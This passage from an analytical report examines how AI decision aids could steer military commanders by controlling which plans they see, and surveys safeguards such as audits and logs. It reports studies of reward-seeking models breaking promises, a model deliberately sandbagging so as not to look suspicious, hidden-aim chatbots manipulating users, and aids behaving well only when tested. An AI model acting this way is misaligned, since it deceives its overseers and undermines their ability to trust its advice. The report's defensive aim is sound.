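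The bigger difference appears when many headquarters use the same model. Suppose 50 headquarters each have a 10 percent chance of leaving out the best plan on a given day. If their errors are independent, about five leave it out on a typical day, and it is extremely unlikely that even half do. If they all use one model with a single fault that affects every headquarters at once, the average is still five, but on about nine days in ten none of them leaves out the best plan, and on the remaining day all 50 do.

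Shared habits also make an army predictable. If 50 commanders each toss a coin to choose between two equally good plans, about half choose each plan. If they all follow a model that favours the second plan it is given, nearly all choose the same one. None of them has made a mistake, but an enemy with access to a similar model could guess what they will do.

A second headquarters can't provide much of a check if it puts the same file into the same model. Using a different company's model may not help either. The seven models that always chose the cancelled missile strategy came from five companies in the United States, France and China. All seven read the same case file, though, which may explain some of their agreement. Defense One reports a related worry from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that military users might depend too heavily on a single untrustworthy tool.

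Human staff officers' judgments are not fully independent of one another, since officers attend the same schools and follow the same doctrine. But Last's 31 professionals had similar training and still spread their choices across all three strategies.

### What an aid may improve

A fault in a decision aid that 50 headquarters share is easier to repair than a separate fault in each headquarters. In the Air Force experiment, one change to an algorithm would have made many more recommendations valid, and developers could have made that change for every user at once. Retraining 50 staffs would take much longer.

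Aids also seem to be getting better at producing workable plans. After the 2025 weapons-matching experiment, Major General Robert Claude said people would still have to check whether all the plans were viable (Breaking Defense, 2025). In the later Nellis experiment, nearly all of the best tool's plans were viable, and Colonel Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, or invented information (Breaking Defense, 2026).

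Last recommends using AI to expose disagreements in the evidence instead of settling them. An aid could mark where a programme's estimate differs from an independent one, then show how the best plan depends on which estimate is used. Some evidence suggests that models can do this kind of analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 11.5 out of 15 on Last's measure of decision quality, compared with 7.3 for the other models and an estimated 10.3 for the people. Its nine incremental plans scored highest of all.

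Developers can also run the same problem through a model 1,000 times, varying the order of the plans, and each run starts with no record of the previous one. An army can't test a staff this way because its officers would remember the earlier runs.

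## How a decision aid with its own aims could steer a commander

A decision aid has an aim of its own if it favours an outcome the commander did not ask for and adapts what it shows to bring that outcome about. Software can meet this definition without being conscious or wanting anything as a person does. For instance, an aid might leave an air landing off its list of options only when the commander would otherwise choose it. If it left air landings off every list because its weather data was faulty, that would be a flaw rather than an aim.

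The argument that such an aid could steer a commander has four premises:

1. The aid favours some outcomes over others.
2. It controls much of what the commander sees.
3. What the commander sees affects the choice.
4. The resulting bias is hard to tell from the ordinary discretion of a staff.

Experiments on defaults, framing and anchoring support the claim that presentation affects choice, although few of them involved officers. How much the aid controls depends on the headquarters. The aid is one source among several if the staff reads the raw intelligence and drafts its own plans. But a single system that gathers the intelligence, picks the targets and sets out the options, as Agent Network is meant to, may supply nearly everything the commander sees. The claims about aims and detection are more open to dispute.

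### Aims learned in training

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Such a model might learn to do the task as its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two behaviours look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

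Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that included no safety training. They trained copies further on thousands of invented documents. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and company leaders who want honesty, and for others they described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a coding task that gave it a reason to break the promise.

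| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader believed to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same was true in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. In tests of harmless habits, such as which quotation marks to use in code, the grader's supposed preference also influenced the model more as training went on, though this increase was clearer on some tasks than on others.

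This is good evidence that training can produce an aim nobody intended, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The extra training on invented documents may also have changed the copies in other ways. A drive for high scores is not a preference about battles, though it could indirectly become one. If developers scored a military aid by how often commanders approved its plans, a reward-seeking aid would favour the list of options most likely to be approved, even if commanders would be harder to persuade of a better plan.

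Reward-seeking would also make acceptance tests less informative, because an aid might behave well only when it expected to be graded. Højmark and colleagues cite a case Anthropic disclosed in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution. Its stated reason was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". AI developers run sabotage evaluations to test whether a model can covertly undermine the work or decisions of the people it is supposed to help.

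### Aims set by a supplier or an intruder

An aid's aims could also come directly from its supplier, as well as emerging in training. For example, a supplier could instruct its aid to favour plans that use the company's own drones. In September 2026 a US federal appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

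The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A limit that a supplier announces differs from a hidden preference because commanders who know about the limit can plan around it. The government's argument concerned the company's power over its models. Any supplier that can update its software has this kind of power to some degree.

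An intruder, such as an enemy intelligence service, might need to influence only one decision, and might not even need access to the model to do it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin studied aids that recommend an answer and show how much each fact counted towards it. One task was to judge from a person's age, education, job and other details whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Li and Yin used the answers of 42 to 80 people per task to train a program that predicted how people respond to such explanations. They then kept the recommendations the same and changed only the explanations to push people towards chosen answers. In the income task, they tried to make people rate men as high earners and women as low earners.

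The altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair, and people generally noticed nothing odd. When Li and Yin used the same method to try to improve decisions, people performed better in most tasks. An intruder could similarly leave a commander's list and scores intact and change only the reasons beside them. *Position* (2025) describes another attack, which exploits the way people make decisions one after another. An intruder targeting a headquarters might wait until the commander trusted the aid.

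### Experiments with hidden aims

Other researchers have given chatbots a secret goal and measured how far people move towards it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people each faced three imaginary decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. Some got a neutral chatbot, some got one with secret instructions to promote a harmful option, and some got one with the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics.

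| Chatbot | Moved to a harmful option, purchases | Moved to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The figures include people who moved from one harmful option to another.)

Giving the chatbot a list of tactics made no detectable difference to these rates, so a hidden aim was enough to steer people. Few participants seemed to suspect anything. In the purchase decisions, 13 percent of those whose chatbot had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29 percent of those whose chatbot also had the tactics. But the products were imaginary and unbranded, so people had little to judge by except the descriptions and the conversation. The tactics also included making up information, so part of the effect may come from lying rather than steering.

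In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested something closer to a supplier's aim, using a real product. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue, and secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Because the labels were random, the sponsored books were no better than the rest. People choosing without any influence would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

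| How the researchers promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| High in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

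(The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

Arguing for the books affected people's choices far more than putting them first, which had little effect. An aid that discusses plans with a commander may therefore have much more influence than one that only sorts them. Concealment halved the chatbot's gain over the 20 percent expected by chance, and an aid that had to hide its steering would face the same trade-off between secrecy and influence. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly. Commanders may be harder to sway, though, because they often have strong views about a plan, while most people have none about which of many unfamiliar books to read.

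A chatbot can also influence people without open manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements, while a comparison group read cards that favoured one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

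On public policy, the model used such tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to and in 8.8 percent when not. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, with no significant difference between the two versions. Counting fearful or guilt-inducing phrases would therefore be a poor way to judge how much an aid had influenced a commander. The results varied by subject and country. On supplements, the model with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a view that people already leaned towards. This variation is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these percentages to officers.

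In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither a chat with ChatGPT-5.5 nor one with a human adviser changed how much of a possible £97 lottery prize people chose to give to a malaria charity. Most of the 572 participants made this choice, while the others served as the human advisers. People may have firmer views about their own generosity than about an unfamiliar book.

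Evidence on warnings is also mixed. The warning and labels in the book experiment did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. More specific warnings worked much better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, the screen flagged each manipulative message and explained the tactic and the aim behind it. These participants' beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's goal. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had set the hidden aim themselves, and an army might not know.

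### Learning how to steer

The idea of training software to steer people is older than current chatbots. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to imitate how people had played simple games. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by letting it practise on the imitation, and tested it on real people.

In one game, 157 people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and some choices earned a reward. An AI adversary promoted one side by deciding in advance which squares would carry a reward on each turn, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side. People still chose the promoted side 70 percent of the time. Without being programmed to do so, the adversary had learned to place rewards on that side when people were likely to choose it, and to use up the other side's rewards when people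 were unlikely to choose them. Counting the rewards would not have revealed the steering, because both sides had the same number.

A military aid could learn in this way only with enough data on how commanders choose. The game had many turns and an immediate result after each, which is far more practice than campaign planning offers. A target-ranking system that records thousands of approvals and refusals comes closer to the game.

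### When the commander knows the aim

Most participants in these experiments did not know the software's aims. A commander who does know them can discount its advice. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much useful information still gets through in that case. They studied cheap talk, meaning messages sent without expense or commitment.

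Suppose an aid has calculated how many troops a river crossing needs, while the commander knows only that every number from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely. The commander wants to send exactly the number needed, but the aid aims for 1,000 more. For both, the harm from missing their target grows with the square of the error. If the commander believed every figure, the aid would add 1,000 to the true one. A commander who expected this would subtract 1,000, so the aid would add 2,000, and so on. Because each correction would lead the aid to exaggerate more, the commander could not trust a precise figure.

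A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the aid says "small" when the crossing needs fewer than 3,000 troops and "large" when it needs more. The commander sends the average of the range, 1,500 or 6,500. When the true need is exactly 3,000, the aid would prefer to send 4,000, so both options miss by 2,500. If the need is lower, the aid prefers the smaller force, and if it is higher, the larger one, so it has no reason to lie.

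If *b* is the aid's bias as a share of the whole range, the most messages that can remain credible is the largest whole number *N* for which:

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

Here *b* is 0.1, so *N* is 2. A bias below about 833 troops would allow at least three messages. With a bias of 2,500 or more, no message is informative, and the commander sends 5,000 troops whatever message the aid sends.

The aid in the example gets no extra troops on average. The commander sends 1,500 troops 30 percent of the time and 6,500 the other 70 percent, which averages 5,000, the same as the average need. The bias does make the commander's decisions less accurate. The typical error (the root mean square) is about 1,760 troops, compared with zero if the aid were honest and 2,890 if it gave no advice. In this model, a bias that the commander fully understands therefore makes the advice less informative but does not shift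 the average decision in the direction the aid is biased.

### A rule that doubles the number of strikes

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that an adviser can get its way more often if it is bound in advance to a rule for what it will report. This can work even on a perfectly rational person who knows the adviser's aim.

Suppose a suspected threat is real 30 percent of the time, and a commander strikes only if the probability that it is real is at least 50 percent. Without advice, the commander never strikes. With an honest aid that always knows the truth, the commander strikes 30 percent of the time. Now suppose the aid favours strikes, and recommends one whenever the threat is real and in three-sevenths of the cases where it is not.

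Out of 100 cases, the aid recommends a strike in all 30 with a real threat and in 30 of the 70 without one. A recommendation therefore means that the threat is real with probability 30/60, or exactly 50 percent, and the commander strikes. The commander knows the rule, makes no mistake in reasoning, and strikes 60 percent of the time. (If a commander might hesitate at exactly 50 percent, the aid can recommend slightly fewer false strikes.)

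More generally, if *p* is the probability that a threat is real and *c* is the commander's higher cut-off, the aid can get strikes in at most a share *p*/*c* of cases. To do so, it recommends a strike in this share of the cases without a threat:

*q* = *p*(1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *p*))

A stricter commander leaves the aid much less room:

| Commander's cut-off | False cases in which the aid recommends a strike | Share of all cases struck | Share of all cases struck wrongly |
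|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3/7 | 60% | 30% |
| 75% | 1/7 | 40% | 10% |
| 90% | 1/21 | 33% | 3% |

A cut-off of 50 percent means that a wrong strike and a missed threat are equally bad. Without the aid, this commander misses a real threat in 30 percent of cases, and with it, the commander strikes wrongly in 30 percent of cases. The aid therefore leaves the commander no better off, even though its information is correct every time.

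The result depends on the aid being bound to its rule. If it could decide afresh in each case, it would recommend a strike every time. The commander would then learn nothing from a recommendation and would never strike.

Software can be held to a fixed rule more closely than a staff officer can. An army can fix one version of an aid, run it on thousands of past cases and measure how often its recommendations are right. A supplier that wanted more strikes could adjust the aid to recommend more of them until it only just met the army's standard, and the test results would still be accurate. But if an aid behaves differently when it detects a test, the results don't show what rule it follows in use. An aid that recommended only correct strikes in testing could later recommend a strike in every case, and a commander who believed the test results would approve them all.

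### Rival information

A second source of information weakens an aid's influence even if the commander does not suspect the aid. Suppose the commander also has a drone that classifies each threat correctly 80 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the aid's behavior. After the aid's recommendation has raised the probability that a strike is warranted to 50 percent, the drone's report moves it to 80 or 20. The commander now strikes only when the drone's report supports the recommendation. Strikes fall from 60 percent of all cases to 30 percent, and wrong strikes fall from 30 percent of all cases to 6 percent.

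An aid that took the drone into account could recover some of its influence by sorting a sixth of all cases into a "high risk" group, in which 80 percent of threats are real, and the rest into a "low risk" group, in which 20 percent are. The commander would strike every high-risk case whatever the drone showed, and a low-risk one only if the drone reported a real threat. The commander would then strike in 43 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent using the drone alone. The error rate would be 20 percent either way, but with the aid more of the errors would be wrong strikes.

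The drone helps only if the aid does not control its footage. A headquarters that feeds every sensor into the same system and reads the results on the same screen may have no independent way to check the aid, however many sensors it uses.

### Repeated outcomes

Commanders can also judge an aid by its results. If an army believes an aid's strike recommendations are right 90 percent of the time, but only five of the first ten are right, the army should already be suspicious. An aid that was 90 percent accurate would do that badly in only about one in 600 sets of ten. An aid that aimed to keep its influence would therefore have a reason to be honest most of the time.

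A decision aid can also use honesty to build trust that it exploits later. Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary in a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person had 20 units of money and could entrust some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. When trained to earn as much as possible, the adversary made generous repayments at first, cut them sharply once people were cooperating and returned nothing in the last round. Good early results therefore do not guarantee good later ones, especially if the last decision matters most. El-Sayed and colleagues add that long interactions with an AI system allow influence in steps too small for people to notice.

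Experience protects best when decisions are frequent and their results are clear. A radar operator may learn within minutes whether a track was a missile, but a commander approves few campaign plans and never sees how the rejected ones would have turned out. Even with strikes, an army may examine what it hit but learn little about the targets it left alone.

### Telling an aim from ordinary discretion

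A decision aid with a hidden aim can be hard to catch because the lists of options it offers can look ordinary. Suppose 12 plans are feasible, including a road attack and an air landing, and the commander has time to consider three. There are 220 possible lists of three plans. An aid that favoured the road attack could offer any of the 45 that include it but leave out its main rival, the air landing. A staff that picked three plans at random would produce one of those 45 lists about a fifth of the time, so a single such list would not show that the aid had a hidden aim.

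A pattern across several decisions is more informative, since a random selection would favour the road attack in this way five times in a row only about once in 2,800 tries. But staffs do not choose at random, and an honest staff might keep leaving out air landings because aircraft are scarce. An investigator would need to know which outcome the aid was supposed to favour, and whether its lists changed when the commander's preferences did. The bias is therefore hard to spot in one decision but easier to spot over a long series, if someone keeps records and checks them.

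There is no publicly known case of a military decision aid steering a commander towards an aim of its own. This is a serious objection to the claim that such steering happens, but its strength depends on how likely a case would be to become public. If each case had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59 percent chance that five separate cases all remained unknown. However, treating the lack of known cases as a sign of skilful concealment makes the claim impossible to test.

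The public knows about cases where human staffs steered decisions largely because people who were present later talked to reporters or wrote memoirs. The nearest equivalent for a decision aid would be a record of the options it generated and then dropped.

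## Safeguards against steering through the option set

Some safeguards change what a commander does before seeing a list of plans, others change the list or the screen, and others let an army check afterwards whether its lists favor certain kinds of plans. A safeguard against one effect may not prevent another. Writing down a casualty estimate before seeing the list may protect a commander against anchoring, but it does not restore a plan that the decision aid left out.

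| Safeguard | Effect it addresses | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander records an estimate and some plans first | Anchoring, missing plans | Time, and good advice may go unused | The commander enters a token answer |
| The aid hides its confidence score until then | Pull of confidence labels | A short delay | The score sways the final decision anyway |
| Each outcome appears as both a gain and a loss | Framing | Longer briefings | The choice of baseline still favours one plan |
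| The order of plans varies | Position on the list | Briefings are harder to compare | Urgent items end up last |
| No plan is ticked or drafted in advance | Defaults | Nothing happens if nobody answers | The top place acts as a recommendation |
| Questioning a plan is as easy as approving it | Effort | More queries for the staff | Superiors punish delay |
| The aid shows distinct plans and lists what it rejected | Omission, near-copies | More to read | The extra plans are straw men |

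### Judging first and looking for reasons against

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. In the usual version for decision aids, people must commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Other versions make them wait for the recommendation or show it only on request.

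A commander could write down expected casualties and two or three plans worth considering before opening the aid's list. If one of those plans is an air landing and the list doesn't include one, the commander can easily see the omission. This works only for plans the commander can think of.

The evidence for forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier research that, in one-off decisions, forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found forcing could make automation bias worse. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) compared showing AI advice immediately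 with showing it later, and concluded that neither suits every use.

Recording a judgement first also does not stop a label on the adviser from affecting the final answer. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets answered first and then saw a reminder of their answer, but they still switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested.

Judging first can also make experts ignore good advice. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays first made less use of an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that users also tend to dislike forcing, and that it most helps people already inclined to reason carefully. Requiring officers to record a judgment doesn't ensure that they think hard about it.

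Talbert proposes a milder version for targeting, in which the aid shows its recommendation at once but reveals its confidence score only after the analyst has recorded a judgement. The recommendation can still influence that judgement. Hiding both until the analyst has recorded it would protect it better, and would let the army calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the analyst then moves towards the recommendation.

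Another method, "consider the opposite", asks people why the machine's answer might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison* cites earlier research in which this significantly reduced over-reliance, though users found the most effective methods frustrating. Recent results on related methods vary with the bias:

- *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) tested a workshop for students and practitioners who design software. It significantly reduced anchoring and over-optimism, but not confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Nobody has yet tested whether the benefit lasts.
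- Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gave 3,793 British and American adults scenarios about decoys, anchors and two other biases. Some saw AI advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI advice could reduce bias, but how well it did so depended on its design and on which bias was involved.
- *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments on classifying tissue samples, in which a warning that the AI could be wrong made people less likely to take on its bias.

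It may help to combine an early judgement with a search for evidence against it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who simply kept an open mind did little better. The best reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence that it was wrong.

### Changing the screen

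An aid can describe each outcome fully, for instance as "200 live and 400 die". The experiments by DeKay and Gaines showed that this removes only part of the framing effect and isn't itself neutral. The aid also needs one fixed baseline, which the commander should approve along with the criteria.

Varying the order in which an aid lists plans spreads the advantage of being listed first, but an army should not fully randomize every list. If a commander can review only 60 of 100 targets, a random order would leave an average of 40 percent of the urgent targets unreviewed. The aid can avoid this by listing the most urgent group first and shuffling only within groups of equal urgency. For a short list of plans, the aid could show the deputy commander the reverse order. If the two officers then prefer different plans, they have a reason to review the plans again.

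An aid can leave every option unselected, which adds only one click for the commander. It can also treat the plans equally by drafting an order for all of them or for none. The evidence for this safeguard comes from civilian research on defaults. Missile defence may need an exception.

Talbert gives the example of a screen that takes five clicks to question a target but only one to approve it. He wants questioning a target to be as easy as approving it, with quick access to the underlying evidence. He would also require a one-sentence reason for each strike and, where staffing allows, have different people find the target and authorise the attack. He reports no test of these measures, and expects them to strain manpower, cause delay and tempt units to work around them or comply only in form. He also argues that no screen design will protect officers' judgement if their careers suffer when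 they hesitate.

### Evaluative AI

Miller, a computer scientist, proposed a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI. Most decision aids give an answer and then defend it. Miller's would usually give no recommendation. Instead, it shows the evidence for and against whatever hypothesis the user wants to examine:

1. The aid may narrow a long list to the likely options, without picking one.
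2. The user chooses an option to examine.
3. The aid shows the evidence that supports it and the evidence that counts against it.
4. The user repeats this for other options and can compare any two of them.
5. The user decides, and records the evidence, the rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

A commander who proposed a river crossing might learn that bridging equipment is available and the far bank is lightly held, but that the river is rising and enemy guns can reach the only good site. The commander could then ask for the same analysis of an air landing. An ordinary aid that favoured a road attack would mostly explain why that attack was better.

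Le and colleagues built a version that measures how strongly each piece of evidence *x* supports a hypothesis *h*:

weight of evidence = log( P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) )

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose an enemy builds fuel depots in the north before 60 percent of northern attacks, but only 20 percent of the time otherwise. Finding depots there has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. If radio silence in the north precedes 25 percent of northern attacks and occurs 50 percent of the time otherwise, its weight is log 0.5, or about −0.7. If the two signs are independent, they multiply the odds of a northern attack by 1.5, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 60 percent. The aid shows the two weights and leaves the conclusion to the user.

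In the first controlled test, 302 people judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, while others saw no prediction, only the evidence for each of the three prices.

| Measure | Prediction shown | Evidence only, all options |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
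| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The two groups took about the same time. But Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. If both rates stayed the same with a better AI, people would make fewer of these two mistakes with the evidence-only design only when the AI was wrong more than about 24 percent of the time. If it was wrong 10 percent of the time, they would make them in 27 percent of cases without a prediction and 23 percent with one.

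Misleading evidence also remained a problem. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, but the true price was high. In a follow-up study, every participant without a prediction chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from the evaluative design, which let people open evidence for and against. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.23 with the evaluative design, 0.20 for people working alone and 0.17 for people who saw just a recommendation, but the differences were not statistically significant. People with the evaluative design took about 10 seconds longer per case than those who saw just a recommendation, and only 63 percent opened the evidence every time.

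A design can also change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how many. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Accuracy was about the same with or without AI help, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes. Adding an explanation made this effect larger. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

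The measured shift was 0.19 on a standard scale for this threshold. Suppose an officer recognises 50 of 100 real missile launchers and mistakes 16 of 100 harmless trucks for launchers. A shift of that size would raise these figures to about 58 and 21. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it but no less prone to the shift. The advantage of the evidence-only design is less certain. It produced a shift of 0.09 in the same direction, about halfway between the results with no AI and with a recommendation. Miller helped write both of the favourable studies, and none of the three tested military planners.

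Evaluative AI reduces the influence of a recommendation but only partly addresses the omission of options. In Miller's skin disease example, the aid highlights three of seven possible diagnoses and keeps the other four on the screen. There are too many feasible military plans to display them all, so an aid that narrows the list still selects which plans the commander sees. Miller also concedes that evaluative AI does not establish what people value, and a choice between speed and casualties depends on those values. He intends it for important, infrequent decisions when people have time to explore the options. An air defence crew with seconds to react may need an aid that recommends an action.

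### The option generator

In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, French and Lindsay (2022) would let AI propose courses of action as long as it always offers more than one. Their option generator would sort large amounts of data, present several workable plans with the pros and cons of each, and point out doubtful assumptions. It could also remind troops of the rules of engagement, but people would interpret the law. During a tense encounter, it might report that a car appears to be civilian and is not carrying a heavy load, without recommending a response.

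French and Lindsay argue that a single option becomes "the voice of authority". They also hope a range of plans will help people under stress, who may think they have only two choices when they have more.

Their case rests largely on automation bias. They cite a flight simulator study in which people with an automated aid noticed 59 percent of the problems it failed to announce, while people without one noticed 97 percent. The result also raises concern about the option generator, since people who rely on an aid to list their options may be just as likely to miss one it leaves out.

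In another example, French and Lindsay write that the crew of the USS Vincennes accepted the combat system's mistaken identification of a fighter, but Kahn and colleagues report the opposite. If French and Lindsay are right, the crew needed to be more sceptical of the system.

The model does little to prevent bias in the selection of options. French and Lindsay warn that programmers' prejudices and poor training data can get into software, and they want "appropriate" options that balance tactical and strategic goals, but they propose no check on which options the aid selects. An aid could satisfy the rule against a single option by offering three neighbouring fords across the same river, or a favoured plan alongside two absurd ones.

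### Distinct plans and a list of rejections

A stronger rule would require the aid to show the best plan of each kind. The commander would define the kinds beforehand, for instance by the direction of the main attack and how the troops get there. The aid would then show the best ford and an air landing instead of three neighbouring fords. The air landing might score slightly lower than the fords it displaces, but the commander could choose between plans that differ substantially.

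The aid would also list the plans it dropped and why. Some Air Force tools have produced about 300 solutions per problem, so the list has to group them by reason. It might show, for example, that 210 lacked fuel, 60 were near-copies of a plan the aid kept and 30 broke a restriction. The commander could then open any group and see its best plan. An officer who knows that a fuel convoy has just arrived would know to look among the plans that lacked fuel.

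These reasons should come from the filter that removed the plans. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications, so a model that writes the reasons afterwards might produce plausible ones that played no part in the removal.

A list of rejections has two other weaknesses. It can't include plans that the software never generated, so the commander's own list and other sources still matter. An aid required to show variety may also add distinct plans that nobody would choose, and some of these could act as decoys.

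### A paired audit

A paired audit tests whether a feature of the list of options changes decisions. Comparable officers receive the same facts, but the auditors randomly assign each officer a version of the list.

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a study of 372 Danish family doctors, offers a model. The doctors read cases of possible urinary tract infection and made decisions before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. Some were told that the signal came from an AI and others that it came from a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy either way. Any average difference between the groups' responses, beyond chance, must therefore come from the label.

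To test pre-selection, auditors could give every officer the same road attack, river crossing and air landing. For half the officers the form opens with the road attack ticked, and for the other half it opens blank. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares expected to choose the road attack in the two groups, each group needs about this many officers:

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

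The 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

| Share choosing the road attack, blank and ticked | Officers per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 72 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 182 |
| 50% and 65% | 167 | 334 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 770 |

Research on defaults suggests a shift of very roughly 14 percentage points, so 334 officers, split evenly between two forms, would be a reasonable target. Suppose 84 of 167 choose the road attack on the blank form and 109 of 167 choose it on the form where it is already ticked. The shift is 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25, and it is steering because the tick carried no information about the plans.

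Few armies can spare 334 officers, but 42 can provide about as many choices if each works through eight different problems, four with a blank form and four with one plan already ticked. An officer's general taste for bold plans then affects both versions equally. The auditors should also vary which plan is ticked, so that the result doesn't depend on one plan.

The same method can measure the effect of leaving a plan out. If 30 percent of officers choose the air landing when it is on the list, omitting it changes the decision for about that share of comparable officers. To find out which plan they would choose instead, the auditors need a second group whose list lacks the air landing.

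An audit can detect only the effects that auditors think to test, and officers may read more carefully in an exercise than when they are tired during a real operation. An average can also hide opposite effects on different officers. And an audit measures how strongly a list can influence officers, not whether the aid's real lists lean in one direction.

### Logs that reveal a lean

To detect whether an aid steers commanders toward certain plans, an army needs to log every plan the aid generated, with its score and any filter that removed it. The log also needs to include the exact screen the commander saw, the software version and the final choice. Investigators can then look for a pattern across many decisions.

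Suppose a panel of officers reviews 100 logged decisions in which an air landing was feasible. In 50 of them, the commander had told the aid of a preference for air landings, and in the other 50 the commander had not. The aid omitted the air landing 30 times in the first group and 15 times in the second. If the stated preference made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance well under 1 percent of the time. An aid with faulty weather data should omit air landings about equally often in both groups, while an aid that adapts its lists to block them would omit them more often when it knows the commander prefers them.

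The pattern could still have an innocent explanation, since commanders who like air landings may serve where aircraft are scarce. The investigators should rerun the same cases and change only the commander's stated preference. If the air landing disappears from the list when the commander is known to favour it, scarce aircraft can't be the reason.

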